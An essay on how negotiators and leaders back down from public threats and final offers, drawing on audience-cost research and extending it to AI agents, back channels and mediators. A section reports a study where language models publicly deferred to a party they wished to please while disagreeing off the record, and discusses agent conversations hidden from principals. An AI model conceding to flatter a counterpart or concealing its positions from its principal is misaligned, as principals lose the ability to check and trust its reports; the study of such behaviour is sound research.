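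The result is surprising because any leader can say this about any retreat. It may work because Americans want to know whether their president is looking after them, and a president who claims to have put the country ahead of personal pride is assuring them of that. Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, found something similar in a survey experiment about an imaginary conflict between China and Japan. Their results suggest that Chinese leaders could calm a belligerent public by pointing to the economic costs of war or to China's identity as a peaceful country.

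This exit depends on an audience that shares the principal's interests. A purchasing manager can tell the board that the firm needed the parts by Monday, and the board may be satisfied. But if the espresso dealer's agent writes, "We need the shelf space by Friday, so we'll take $850," other customers have no reason to be pleased for the dealer, and the buyer, who now knows the dealer is in a hurry, may well go back to $800. The excuse is more useful in the dealer's report to a business partner than in a message to the buyer.

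### Doing less than the threat

A negotiator can also carry out part of a threat, or a milder version of it. Erik Lin-Greenberg called this "backing up" in *Backing up, not backing down* (2019). Leaders who threaten military force and then decide against it often impose sanctions instead, and Lin-Greenberg found that such substitutes can reduce audience costs. Threatening economic sanctions also worked as an exit in Quek and Johnston's experiment. The original threat looks less empty when the audience sees the other side face some consequence.

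Suppose the agent had written that it would withdraw the machine from sale at five o'clock unless the buyer paid $900. At five it could withdraw the one-year warranty instead and sell the machine without it for $850. If the warranty would have cost the dealer $20 in repairs on average, the dealer concedes $30 rather than $50, and the buyer has lost the warranty by holding out. But a buyer who valued the warranty may offer less than $850.

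A substitute does not always satisfy the audience. An American survey experiment on nuclear threats suggests some of the limits and tests whether careful wording can make an excuse unnecessary.

### Wording that leaves room

In the experiment, 1,001 American adults read about a fictional President Smith, who announced on social media that North Korea was about to use chemical weapons. Some read only the announcement. Others also read an ambiguous threat that the response would be "absolutely overwhelming and devastating" and that all military options were on the table. The rest read an explicit threat to use nuclear weapons. North Korea attacked anyway, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops on Okinawa, and the president retaliated with either nuclear or conventional weapons.

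A president who made the ambiguous threat and then used conventional weapons was about as popular as one who had made no threat. After the explicit threat, the same conventional response was significantly less popular. Even a substitute as substantial as conventional retaliation didn't make up for breaking an explicit threat. The ambiguous threat also didn't give the president a reason to use nuclear weapons, because respondents disapproved of using them more than of holding back.

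Some scholars had worried that vague nuclear threats would trap presidents into carrying them out. These respondents left the president free not to carry out the threat, though a real president who wrongly expected punishment could still feel trapped.

In a small follow-up study, 151 people thought a nuclear response was only slightly more likely after the explicit threat than after the ambiguous one, and the difference was not significant. If opponents read threats the same way, a vague threat might frighten them nearly as much and be much easier to drop. That would weaken the usual objection to vagueness, which is that a threat that is easy to abandon is also easy to ignore. But the respondents were members of the American public, and a North Korean general could read the same words differently.

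The dealer's agent could have used this exit by writing "we're asking $900 and don't expect to go lower". But it has to choose such wording at the start. An agent that has already written "final" can only look for flexibility in the terms it left unstated, for example by explaining that the $900 included delivery and that a buyer who collects the machine can have it for $850.

It may also be easier to harden a soft position than to soften a hard one. Levy and colleagues found a smaller penalty for a president who promised to stay out of a war and then fought than for one who abandoned a threat. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) repeated the experiment in 2021 and again found a penalty for abandoning a threat, but none for abandoning the promise. This probably doesn't carry over to prices, because a buyer who expects to pay $850 after reading something the agent wrote is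 likely to feel cheated when the price turns out to be $900.

### Proposing the compromise oneself

Brutger (2020), in *The Power of Compromise*, tested whether leaders look better if they turn a retreat into a settlement. In two of the experiments, with 604 and 1,204 Americans, a president threatened to use force against an invader but did not follow through. In one version, the president held the military back and the invader took 20% of the disputed territory. In another, the two sides agreed on a settlement that gave the invader the same 20%. The settlement raised the president's approval rating by about 15 percentage points in one experiment and 14 in the other.

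This is a good test of face because the material loss was the same. The territory went to the invader either way, and only the story of how it got there changed. The larger experiment also asked how much the president's reputation had suffered, and Brutger estimated that these judgements accounted for more than half of the effect. (Such estimates are rough, because people who like an outcome for some other reason may also say that it did the president no harm.)

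Who makes the proposal also matters. Respondents gave the highest ratings to a president of their own party who had proposed the settlement rather than accepted one from the invader. Proposing a deal makes a leader appear to be directing events rather than following them. *The Power of Compromise* concludes that leaders who take the initiative can reduce or even eliminate the audience costs of compromising. Liberal audiences support compromise more than conservative ones do, which in the United States gives Republican presidents more room to make deals.

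One of Brutger's experiments used a dispute over money rather than territory. In the scenario, a foreign company claimed $15 billion from the United States for refusing a permit, and the Obama administration said it would fight the claim until the arbitrators decided. The administration then settled for 20% of the claim. Either the administration or the company proposed the settlement, depending on the version. Brutger reports that the effects of compromise did not depend on whether the dispute was about security or investment.

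Brutger also cites the Agadir crisis of 1911, a dispute over Morocco. The British minister David Lloyd George warned Germany in a public speech that Britain would not stand aside and be humiliated, and the newspapers eagerly took up the warning. By September the British government had softened its position. Germany received land in the Congo, France got its protectorate in Morocco, and the British public did not punish its leaders. It probably helped that each side could point to something it had gained.

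For the espresso machine, the agent can write, "If you collect it today, I can do $850." The dealer then avoids a delivery, and the buyer has done something in return. If the agent offered $850 without the condition, the buyer might treat it as the new asking price and suggest $825, halfway between $850 and the earlier offer. This exit is riskier in practice than it looks in a survey, because Brutger's respondents saw only finished settlements, whereas the agent's buyer can still ask for more.

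### Help from the other side

A negotiator's opponent often has good reason to make retreat easier. In *Untying Hands*, Quek (2021) found that a state could use counterthreats, reassurances and appeals to norms to reduce the audience costs another state's leader would face for breaking a public promise not to give way. The leader can justify backing down by saying that a serious counterthreat has made standing firm too dangerous, or that a reassurance has made it unnecessary.

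Counterthreats seem a poor choice for anyone who can't test them first, and a reassurance is less likely to backfire. Quek and Johnston found that US military threats could make the Chinese public more hostile and prevent de-escalation. Johnson's students also became more defiant when threatened in front of someone they wanted to impress.

The espresso buyer could write, "I can see your prices are fair, and I wouldn't ask if I needed the delivery and installation." Goffman called this *giving face*, arranging for someone else to take a better line than they could have taken alone. The buyer gives up nothing, and the agent gets a reason to accept $850. An agent bargaining for a buyer could do the same whenever a seller has called a price final, although a seller who gets the same compliment from every buyer's software will soon stop noticing it.

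### Exits that software can supply

An AI agent can support some excuses for backing down better than a person can, for example by keeping a record of what it knew and when. If the agent called $900 final at two o'clock, the technician uploaded a photograph of the scratch at three, and the agent accepted $850 five minutes later, the log supports the claim that the scratch was the reason. A human seller who says "we've just noticed a scratch" usually has no such record. A log that the dealer can edit proves little, but the marketplace could time-stamp the entries and show the buyer only the relevant one.

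Software can also search quickly for a package that hides the concession. Suppose water filters and a cleaning kit cost the dealer $30 and are worth $50 to the buyer. The agent can include them and keep the price at $900 instead of cutting it to $850. The dealer is left with $870 after paying for the extras, $20 more than with the price cut, and the buyer is no worse off. To anyone who looks only at the price, the agent appears to have stood firm. The package fails if the buyer has only $850 to spend, and it hides little from a rival customer whose software prices the extras.

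An AI mediator could propose $850 so that neither side has to. It might privately ask each side whether they would accept that price, and announce the result only if both agree. The dealer can then say yes without weakening the $900 position, because a buyer who says no won't learn the dealer's answer. Pruitt and Johnson's results suggest that negotiators find it easier to concede when a mediator suggests it, but they did not study suggestions from a machine.

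*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment with an AI mediator. Small groups in Britain wrote down their views on divisive political questions. A language model then drafted statements that the whole group might endorse and revised them in response to criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. It is encouraging that people will accept a machine's wording on subjects where they disagree. But participants lost no money by agreeing to a statement, and they had not announced a final position to an opponent, so the experiment doesn't show whether a machine's suggestion would make negotiators feel less weak when they concede.

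A mediator that always suggests the midpoint also invites manipulation. If the buyer expects this and opens at $700 instead of $800, the midpoint falls to $800. The dealer would rather sell to the wholesaler for $820, so there is no sale, although any price between $820 and $850 would have suited both. The mediator could ask for each side's true limit, but then both sides have reason to lie.

### When every retreat comes with an excuse

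Inventing a good excuse for backing down used to take some thought. A language model can easily write a plausible one for every abandoned position, so people may stop believing any of them.

Suppose half of all sellers who abandon a "final" price have learned something new and the other half were bluffing. If all the honest sellers explain themselves but only one bluffer in five makes up an explanation, five out of six explanations are true. If software writes an explanation for every bluffer, only half are true. The buyer then learns nothing from an explanation, since half of the sellers were honest to begin with. Sellers still have to give one, because the buyer would take silence as proof of a bluff. And if easy excuses tempt more sellers to bluff, so that four retreats in five are failed bluffs, only one explanation in five is true.

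An excuse may work without convincing anyone. *Justifying Dissent* (2023) studies people who express opinions that are unpopular in their own political camp, such as liberals who oppose defunding the police. In its theoretical model, an available rationale makes it harder for an audience to infer that the speaker holds extreme beliefs, which reduces the social penalty for speaking. By the same logic, the dealer may save face as long as other customers are unsure whether the agent was bluffing. This doubt does less to protect the dealer's reputation for resolve, because customers who see an even chance that "final" was a bluff have good reason to test the next final price.

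Software also makes excuses easier to check. A buyer's agent can look up whether the same model sold for $860 that morning, or ask for the time-stamped photograph of the scratch. If buyers did this routinely, specific, checkable reasons would still be useful, but a vague one such as "new information has come to light" would lose its value. It is less clear how well the appeal to the principal's interest would work, because it contains nothing to check, yet Democrats accepted it from a president they distrusted.

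Those Democrats were judging a single retreat, but a retailer whose chatbot gives 2,000 suppliers the same reason for backing down from a final offer is relying on them not to compare messages.

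## Private talks and back channels

A negotiator who backs down where nobody can see doesn't need an excuse. A *back channel* is a confidential line of negotiation that runs beside the public one or replaces it. Wanis-St. John (2006), in *Back-Channel Negotiation*, adds that such talks have official approval, unlike the peace efforts of private citizens. In 1985, for example, South Africa's justice minister, Jacobus Coetsee, began meeting the imprisoned Nelson Mandela in prisons, hospitals and private homes. President P. W. Botha later authorised the talks but insisted that other cabinet members not be told at first.

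Back channels are useful outside diplomacy too. During New York City's transit strike in December 2005, the two sides attacked each other at news conferences and on picket lines while a back channel let them resume talks privately.

Wanis-St. John (2016), in *Back Channel Negotiation*, summarises the trade-offs that Snyder and Diesing found in international crises:

| | In public | In secret |
|---|---|---|
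| **Threats** | More credible, but harder to retreat from, and dangerous if both sides make them | Easier to deny and withdraw, but less forceful |
| **Concessions** | Hard to take back, and they make further concessions difficult | Easier to explore without commitment, but the negotiator gives up the leverage of a public position |

On this account, secrecy makes retreat easier but weakens threats. A weaker threat may still work, though, if secrecy also makes it easier for the other side to give in.

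### Why a private threat can be enough

Fearon's theory of audience costs suggests that leaders who want an opponent to believe their threats should make them in public. In *Efficient Secrecy* (2007), Kurizaki models a crisis in which the target of the threat has an audience too.

For example, suppose a government faces a demand for some territory and would lose 4 by conceding it. The government thinks that resisting carries a 60% chance of an attack in which it would lose 10, so it expects to lose 6 on average if it resists. If the demand is public, conceding also humiliates the government, which adds 3 to its loss.

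Conceding therefore loses the government 7 if the threat is public but only 4 if it is private, so it resists the public threat and gives in to the private one. The threatener makes the same demand and would attack with the same probability in both cases, but it gets the territory only if it makes the threat privately.

The private threat would work even if it were less believable. The government concedes to a private threat if it thinks an attack is more than 40% likely, but to a public one only above 70%. It would therefore concede to a private threat it thinks is 45% likely to be carried out, just as it would to a public threat it is certain about. In the formal model, Kurizaki likewise found that a private threat of limited credibility can be as compelling as a fully credible public one.

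A government can rarely hide the loss of territory, but it may be able to hide the threat that led to it. Kurizaki's example is the Alaska Boundary Dispute between the United States and Britain, which then handled Canada's foreign affairs. A tribunal ended the dispute in 1903 by ruling mostly in America's favour, and Britain could accept the ruling without openly yielding to an American threat.

In commerce, giving in publicly may invite further demands. Suppose a bakery chain tells a flour mill that it will buy elsewhere unless the mill cuts its price. If the chain makes this threat in the trade press and the mill gives in, the mill's other customers will want the same discount. The mill may therefore have to refuse a public demand that it would have accepted if the chain's AI agent had sent it confidentially to the mill's agent.

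### Whether anyone should believe a private message

Many theorists regard private diplomatic messages as *cheap talk*, which proves little because sending it carries no penalty. A state that would never fight can send the same note as one that is ready to. Kurizaki partly accepts this, describing secrecy as effective even though it conveys information poorly. In the example, a government that put the chance of an attack at 30% before the note arrived, and learned nothing from it, would still put it at 30% and resist. If private threats are uninformative, they can work only on targets that were already worried.

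Private messages may still be informative, and one reason is that threats can be risky to send. Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that a threat can damage the whole relationship between two states, even if nobody else hears it. A less determined state therefore has a reason not to bluff, and the target can learn something from receiving a threat. The bakery chain faces a similar risk. Once the mill hears that the chain may leave, it may promise its flour to other customers, so a chain with no other supplier would be foolish to threaten to leave.

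The other reason comes from Yarhi-Milo's *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* (2013) and applies to secret reassurances rather than threats. If a leader who faces strong domestic opposition secretly reassures an enemy, the enemy can punish the leader by revealing the reassurance to voters who would object to it. Yarhi-Milo calls this an "autonomous risk" because the leader no longer controls it, and the leader shows good faith by accepting it.

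This is a form of tying hands in which the enemy decides whether the leader's audience finds out about the talks. It depends on the leader having domestic opponents, since a leader with none would lose little from exposure. The enemy's threat to reveal the talks may also be weak if its own supporters would be just as angry about them.

Yarhi-Milo examined President Nixon's secret assurances to the Chinese leadership in 1972 and the secret talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization that produced the Oslo I Accord in 1993. Both contacts achieved something, so these cases can show how secret reassurance works but not how often it fails.

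*Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2023) tests whether observers find private threats less convincing than public ones. It reports a conjoint experiment, a survey in which researchers randomly vary several features of a scenario to measure the effect of each. The participants, 1,203 US citizens according to the version published in 2024, judged how likely a country was to stand firm in an international crisis. Both kinds of threat made the country seem more likely to stand firm, and public threats did so slightly more. The effect of public threats also depended on domestic conditions, which the paper presents as evidence that audience costs caused the effect.

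The result supports Kurizaki's argument, which needs private threats to be only somewhat credible. If making the threat privately lowered the perceived chance of an attack from 60% to 55%, the government in the example would still concede. But the participants were ordinary citizens assessing a country from outside. They did not have to decide whether to give in, so the experiment did not test whether secrecy makes conceding easier.

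### The missiles in Turkey

The best-known back channel of the Cold War helped end the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962, the United States was blockading Cuba because the Soviet Union had placed nuclear missiles there. The United States had its own missiles in Turkey that could reach the Soviet Union. Openly trading one set for the other might have settled the dispute, but President Kennedy did not want to appear to give in.

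On the evening of 27 October, Kennedy decided to answer the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in two ways, according to the National Security Archive. A formal letter accepted a deal in which the Soviet Union would remove its missiles from Cuba, under verification, and the United States would promise not to invade. Kennedy would also privately assure Khrushchev that the missiles in Turkey would soon be removed, provided that this understanding stayed secret. If the assurance had become known, the public and America's NATO allies would have seen it as a concession to blackmail.

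Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, met alone with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, to deliver the private message. According to Dobrynin's cable to Moscow that night, Kennedy began by warning that an unarmed American reconnaissance plane had been shot down over Cuba, and that the military was demanding permission to return fire, which the government would have to give. Dobrynin interrupted to ask what right American planes had to be there.

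Kennedy was accommodating on Turkey, but he explained that announcing a withdrawal now "would seriously tear apart NATO". The same cable, held by the National Security Archive, records that the government needed four or five months to remove the missiles under NATO's procedures and that the president could say nothing about it in public. According to another copy in the archive, only two or three people besides the Kennedy brothers knew of the offer. The United States quietly removed the missiles in the spring of 1963, as Atomic Archive's *Documents of the Cuban Missile Crisis* notes.

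The conversation combined a private threat with a private concession. President Kennedy seems to have cared less about the missiles in Turkey than about how the exchange would look, since he was willing to give them up within months. The delay helped make a withdrawal in spring look less like part of a deal made in October. But the secrecy protected only Kennedy, because Khrushchev had to withdraw his missiles publicly and could mention only the promise not to invade Cuba. The cable cannot show that the offer on Turkey changed Khrushchev's mind.

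Khrushchev then put the understanding about Turkey in a letter to the president, which Robert Kennedy returned on 30 October. Dobrynin reported that Kennedy preferred to discuss the subject confidentially and orally. A written exchange would have given the Soviet government better evidence to publish if the Americans broke their promise. By Yarhi-Milo's reasoning, that would have made the promise more believable, so Kennedy gave up some credibility to keep the promise deniable.

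### What back channels cost

Secrecy usually protects a deal only temporarily. *The Pros and Cons of Back-Channel Negotiations*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, notes that most agreements must become public before anyone can carry them out. If opponents discover the talks earlier, they may stop a leader from making a promised concession, and the other side will then trust that leader less. A negotiator who expects a leak within days may gain nothing from secrecy.

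People who do not know about the talks cannot influence them. This shuts out possible *spoilers*, groups that want to prevent an agreement, but also people with legitimate interests. *Secrecy, Uncertainty, and Trust* (Corredor and Anderson, 2024) argues that secrecy, uncertainty and limited trust turn back channels into an echo chamber that keeps women and their interests out of peace talks. In a commercial dispute, the people left out might be the warehouse staff who know that a delivery date is impossible.

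An agreement that only a few people helped to make may not survive ratification. Pruitt (2008) warns that heavy reliance on back channels can produce agreements that have too little support or avoid the major issues. Pruitt recommends spending enough time to build a broad central coalition, but this means telling more people, which increases the risk of a leak.

One middle course is to open the talks gradually. Pruitt and two other psychologists, Jeffrey Rubin and Sung Hee Kim, advised mediators to begin behind closed doors, so that audiences don't make the parties unwilling to compromise, and to admit the public once agreement is close. At that point, any audience costs make it harder to abandon the deal.

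Negotiators can also become dependent on secrecy. Wanis-St. John found that Israeli and Palestinian leaders used back channels to achieve breakthroughs between 1994 and 1996, but that relying on them created a need for more back channels and did not resolve the conflict. If the public hears only uncompromising speeches, every later concession will come as a surprise, and leaders will have another reason to hide it.

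### Two agents that know everything

AI agents could create a back channel without secret meetings between people. In *Facilitating Agreements without Information Disclosure*, Bires (2025) proposes that each party give its confidential information to a language model that acts for it. The two models would then talk to each other with full access to both sides' information, but return only limited information to the people they represent. Bires does not report a test of this design.

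Suppose a bakery chain has publicly refused to pay more than $400 a tonne for flour, and a mill has publicly refused to accept less than $430. In fact, the chain would pay up to $420 and the mill would accept as little as $410. Neither wants to move first, but their agents can see that any price between $410 and $420 would work. The agents jointly propose $415, and each firm backs down by $15 without having to discuss its bluff.

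Even a limited result can reveal a lot about the other firm's limit. If the chain knows that the agents always choose the midpoint, it can work out from its own limit of $420 and the price of $415 that the mill would have accepted $410, and use this in next year's talks. If the agents instead chose a random price in the range, the chain would learn from a price of $415 only that the mill's limit was no higher than that. If the agents report that no deal is possible, each firm still learns that the other's limit lies beyond its own.

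The back channel protects the firms from embarrassment, but each firm still has a reason to state a false limit, as it would with a mediator that always suggests the midpoint.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* studies computer agents that can read each other well enough to reveal private information only under certain conditions. For example, the mill's agent might disclose its $410 limit only after confirming that the chain's agent cannot use it to demand a lower price. This addresses a problem that earlier work on transparent agents neglected, but it works only if one agent can reliably predict what another will do.

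The design also hides the agents' conversation from their principals. Richard Walton and Robert McKersie, who studied labour disputes, described union and management negotiators who did this deliberately, meeting in secret so that they could discuss possible concessions frankly without their own side watching. A firm that uses Bires's method accepts this secrecy in advance and may be glad to avoid unnecessary disclosures. But because the conversation is confidential, the mill's owner cannot check whether $415 was a good price or whether the agent gave in too easily.

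### An AI that hears both sides separately

A single AI can also act as a go-between. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested an *information fiduciary*, a third party that both sides can trust with sensitive information because it must not use it against them. Pairs of Americans negotiated by text over a web domain that a geography teacher was selling to a small business owner. Each person's payment depended on how good the final agreement was for them.

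Half the pairs of buyers and sellers kept the deal they reached. For the other half, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 acted as a fiduciary. After the buyer and seller had agreed, it interviewed them separately and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted. Both accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. Participants with access to the fiduciary rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.90 for the others, and considered their agreements fairer.

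The AI kept the price the same in 73 of the 75 proposals and lowered it in the other two. It added terms that the pairs had left out, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. Only 12 of the 75 original deals had included any terms besides the price, and some of those terms just restated the price.

The parties in the experiment had already agreed, so it did not test whether anyone would back down. Yang and Nyarko argue that having an agreement made it safe for the parties to be honest. A buyer with an urgent product launch hides the deadline while the price is being negotiated, because the seller could exploit it. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can mention the deadline, and the seller may turn out to want a quick sale too. As evidence that timing matters, Yang and Nyarko cite a procurement auction experiment in which suppliers knew which project location the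 buyer preferred. Before the auction, 42% of bidders recommended that location, compared with 94% of winners afterward.

Two firms at an impasse are in the earlier position. The mill has good reason to keep its $410 limit secret from a fiduciary it does not completely trust. A better test of backing down would bring in the AI after both sides had declared incompatible final prices, then measure whether they moved from those prices.

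Earlier software for improving completed deals often required the parties to reopen their negotiation. In one study, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient agreement improved it by doing so, and participants in another reported that reopening the talks revived the unpleasant part of bargaining. Yang and Nyarko's participants only had to answer questions and accept or reject a finished proposal. People who have called a price final might also find it easier to approve a proposal than to ask for new talks. However, the satisfaction ratings in Yang and Nyarko's study may partly reflect the extra attention or the promise of a "win-win" offer, since the other pairs had no comparable interview.

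### Logs and deniability

A back channel between AI agents can be private without being deniable, because both principals, the firms that supply their agents, and the platform that connects them may all keep copies of the messages. An agent usually cannot take back a message the way Robert Kennedy could hand back a letter.

In the fiduciary experiment, Yang and Nyarko kept the transcripts of the confidential interviews and had a newer model sort 152 of them by what each participant wanted. This is reasonable for research, but a company that obtained a rival's interviews could use the same technique to find the rival's weak points in an afternoon.

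Firms may also have to hand over records in a lawsuit, because a court can order them to produce relevant documents during *discovery*, the stage before a trial in which the parties exchange evidence. American rules of evidence restrict the use of settlement offers to prove a claim, but they do not make the offers secret. Government investigators may also want access to the records. Wanis-St. John noted in 2016 that people lose control of their data as it passes between organisations, servers and countries, citing that year's dispute between Apple and the US Department of Justice over the contents of a phone.

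How much this matters depends on the damage a leak would do. Suppose five parties each hold a copy of a secret conversation, and each copy independently has a 2% chance of leaking in any year. The chance of at least one leak within three years is about 26%. In the earlier territorial example, the government would still concede to a private threat. It would lose 4 by conceding and, on average, another 0.8 from possible humiliation. That total of 4.8 is less than the 6 it expects to lose by resisting.

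However, a secret concession that comes out later may anger people more than an open one, because the leader also hid it. If the government lost 8 from exposure instead of 3, it would lose about 6.1 on average by conceding, so it would resist. A well-recorded back channel is therefore least useful to leaders who would lose the most from exposure.

Logs make private promises harder to deny, which can also make them more credible. If the mill's agent secretly promises the chain the lowest price of any customer and the mill breaks its word, the chain can show the other customers a signed transcript. On Yarhi-Milo's argument, the chain can believe the promise because the mill would not want those customers to see it. The two firms might delete their exploratory messages to keep them deniable, and save only a signed record of the final terms. But neither can be sure that the other has deleted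 everything, and destroying records when a lawsuit is likely may be illegal.

### What models write when the other side cannot read it

Human negotiators often take a hard line in public and are more flexible in a back channel. Experiments can show whether language models do something similar. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Mohaddes and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 750 simulated debates.

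In each debate, two copies of the same model had to take positions on a promotion at work, a political bill or the submission of a scientific manuscript. On each turn, the model gave a public response that the other participant could read and an off-the-record response that it was told would remain confidential. Descriptions of the participants' relationship varied, and in some debates one participant had a reason to please the other, such as a past favour or a future grant application. Nobody instructed the models to agree or to win.

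The targeted participant's public and off-the-record positions differed in 2.8% of turns when the prompt mentioned no reason to please the other participant, and in 39.9% of turns when it did. Adding details that supported the participant's assigned role did not have this effect, so the change was not just a reaction to a longer prompt. In one promotion debate, a model supported the candidate publicly but wrote off the record that the evidence was insufficient and that it had gone along partly out of respect for its sponsor.

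The models varied enormously:

| Model | Positions differed after a past favour or similar history (% of turns) | Positions differed when future dependence was at stake (% of turns) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 90.7 |
| Grok 4 | 85.3 | 70.7 |
| GLM-5 | 82.7 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.0 | 66.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 37.3 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 20.0 | 21.3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 25.3 | 9.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30.7 | 0.0 |
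| GPT-OSS-120B | 13.3 | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.3 | 9.3 |

Each percentage comes from 75 turns in only 15 debates, and turns in the same debate are likely to resemble each other. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between 9% and over 90% is too large to dismiss.

These models gave way in front of the other participant and disagreed off the record, which is almost the reverse of how a back channel usually works. An agent that behaved like this could tell an important supplier that $415 was a fine price for flour while reporting confidentially to its principal that it was too much. The agent would have backed down before the principal knew there was anything to decide.

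The comparison with diplomacy is imperfect, because "public" here meant visible to the other participant. In a diplomatic back channel, the negotiators can read each other's messages and outsiders cannot. To test an equivalent for AI agents, researchers would need to give two agents a public channel and a hidden one, then see whether they make concessions in the hidden channel that they refuse to make in public.

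In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two agents negotiate how to share road space between self-driving cars and human drivers. Both agents ran the small open model Gemma3-12B. In each of up to five rounds, an agent wrote a private note with its target share and a public message with the share it was claiming. The agents had a deal if their public claims added up to no more than the whole road. Out of 1,080 negotiations, 750 ended in agreement.

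The tone of the private note and the public message matched in only 44.5% of turns. An agent might privately dismiss the other side's argument and then publicly acknowledge it. The share an agent claimed changed much less. Across the five common kinds of mismatch examined, the public claim equaled the private target in 52% to 89% of turns. When the two differed, the public claim was usually lower, whereas a bluffing negotiator would have claimed more than it hoped to get. The largest shift came when agents dismissed an argument privately but acknowledged it publicly. In 39.5% of those turns, the public claim was lower than the private target.

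One negotiation shows that an agent can publicly ask for less than its private target and still not get a deal. The human drivers' agent began with a private target of 40% and a public claim of 30%. By the fourth round, it had raised the target to 55% and the claim to 45%. Each round, the self-driving cars' agent lowered its public claim by as much as the human drivers' agent raised its own, so the two claims always added up to 115% and the talks failed.

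These results come from a single small model, which also classified the tone of the messages. It used somewhat different rules for private and public text, so some of the mismatches may be classification errors. The bids are stronger evidence because they did not need to be interpreted this way.

According to both studies, the private notes and off-the-record answers should not be treated as what the models really thought. An off-the-record answer is another output, produced in response to a prompt that describes a different audience, so it doesn't prove what the model believes. The same caution applies to messages between models in simulated security crises. In the debates, the model did not see its off-the-record answers on its next turn, so they could not serve as a lasting private plan.

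A principal therefore cannot rely on what an agent says in confidence about whether it will hold a price. The principal would learn more by running the same negotiation several times, changing only who can read the messages and how much the agent's firm depends on the other side, and comparing the offers. If the mill's agent accepts $405 from the mill's largest customer but insists on $415 from everyone else, the mill has found a weakness that a confidential interview might have missed.

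## Blaming or disavowing the agent

Once a position is public, a principal can no longer use a private channel to hide its retreat, but it can still issue a *disavowal*, a claim that a statement or act of its agent was not the principal's own. The dealer whose AI agent said in front of other customers that $900 was its final price for an espresso machine could write, "Our software wasn't supposed to say that. We can do $850."

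A disavowal denies that the principal ever held the position, whereas most excuses explain why it changed. A disavowal therefore works only if the audience accepts that the agent chose the position. Customers who think the dealer told the agent to call $900 final will see a bluff followed by a dishonest excuse. Customers who accept the excuse may still think less of the shop for not checking what its software writes.

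### An excuse the buyer can see coming

Suppose a new buyer would pay up to $950 for the machine but has offered $850. The dealer's only alternative is still the wholesaler, who pays $820. If the dealer accepts $850 after calling $900 final, later customers will haggle harder and cost the dealer $60, unless they believe a disavowal.

If there is a 40% chance that later customers will believe the excuse, the dealer expects to lose $36 in later sales. Accepting $850 is then worth $814, so the dealer would rather sell to the wholesaler, and a buyer who knows this pays the $900. If the chance is 60%, accepting is worth $826 and the dealer will take it, so the buyer only has to repeat the offer. The more believable excuse costs the dealer $74, because the dealer ends up with $826 instead of $900.

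The excuse does help with a buyer who really can't pay more than $850, because the dealer gets $826 instead of $820. With these figures, the dealer should want a good excuse only if more than nine buyers in ten have that limit. A government that would otherwise have to fight a war has much more to gain from a way out.

Ideally for the dealer, the buyer would think during the negotiation that the dealer could not disavow the agent, and other customers would believe the disavowal afterwards. A dealer might manage this once, but if a retailer disavows its chatbot every month, its suppliers will learn to ignore the chatbot. A time-stamped record of the agent's instructions is a more durable solution. If it shows that the dealer had told the agent never to call a price final, customers can believe the disavowal without concluding that the dealer's authorised threats are empty.

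People may also discount a message simply because AI helped to write it. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) had participants read a message from a fictional acquaintance, John, with or without a label saying that AI had helped with parts of it. In the larger study (280 participants), the label lowered ratings of John's warmth from 5.83 to 4.75 out of 7 when he apologised, but made no significant difference when he blamed the participant for a failure. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that the label makes a message weaker evidence of the sender's character, whether kind or unkind.

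They did not test threats. If the same thing happens with threats, customers will be less sure that an AI agent's ultimatum reflects the dealer's determination, so the ultimatum will be easier for the dealer to disavow and for customers to ignore. The apology result also suggests that the dealer should write the retraction personally.

### When the delegate is a person

Some consultancies sell themselves partly as targets for blame. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) quotes one that advertises temporary executives who make the unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent boss who follows isn't resented for them.

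Bartling and Fischbacher tested whether people can shift blame by delegating a decision. In their experiment, groups of four students in Zurich had 20 points to divide. A fair split gave everyone 5. An unfair split gave 9 each to the decision-maker and a possible delegate, and 1 each to two receivers. The decision-maker could choose a split or leave the choice to the delegate. A receiver could then give up one point to take away up to seven points from the other players. In another version, the decision-maker could delegate only to a die roll, which had a 40% chance of producing the unfair split.

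| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from the decision-maker | Points taken from the delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Delegate chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Decision-maker chose it when a die was available | 4.64 | 0.35 (had no choice to make) |
| Die chose it | 2.98 | 0.68 (had no choice to make) |

Delegating to a person shifted punishment to the delegate without reducing the total, since the two players together lost about five points either way. When the die chose, total punishment fell by about a quarter, but the decision-maker still lost more than twice as much as after delegating to a person. Decision-makers seem to have understood the advantage of a human delegate, since 56% delegated when receivers could punish, compared with 17% when receivers could not. Receivers continued to punish mainly the delegate even as they gained experience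 over ten rounds.

An AI agent is neither a person nor a die, which affects who gets the blame. Bartling and Fischbacher propose measuring responsibility by how much each person's move raised the probability of the bad result. Suppose customers initially expect a 10% chance that the dealer's shop will issue an ultimatum it won't carry out. The dealer's aggressive instructions to the agent raise the chance to 70%, and the agent then issues one. If customers think of the agent as a person, the dealer is responsible for 60 of the 90 percentage points, or two thirds. If the instructions had been cautious and raised the chance only to 15%, the dealer's share would be about 6%.

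If customers see the agent as a die, the dealer is fully responsible in both cases, because this measure assigns no responsibility to chance. The receivers in Zurich were more lenient than the measure implies, but the direction is the same. A disavowal should work better when the agent appears to have made a choice.

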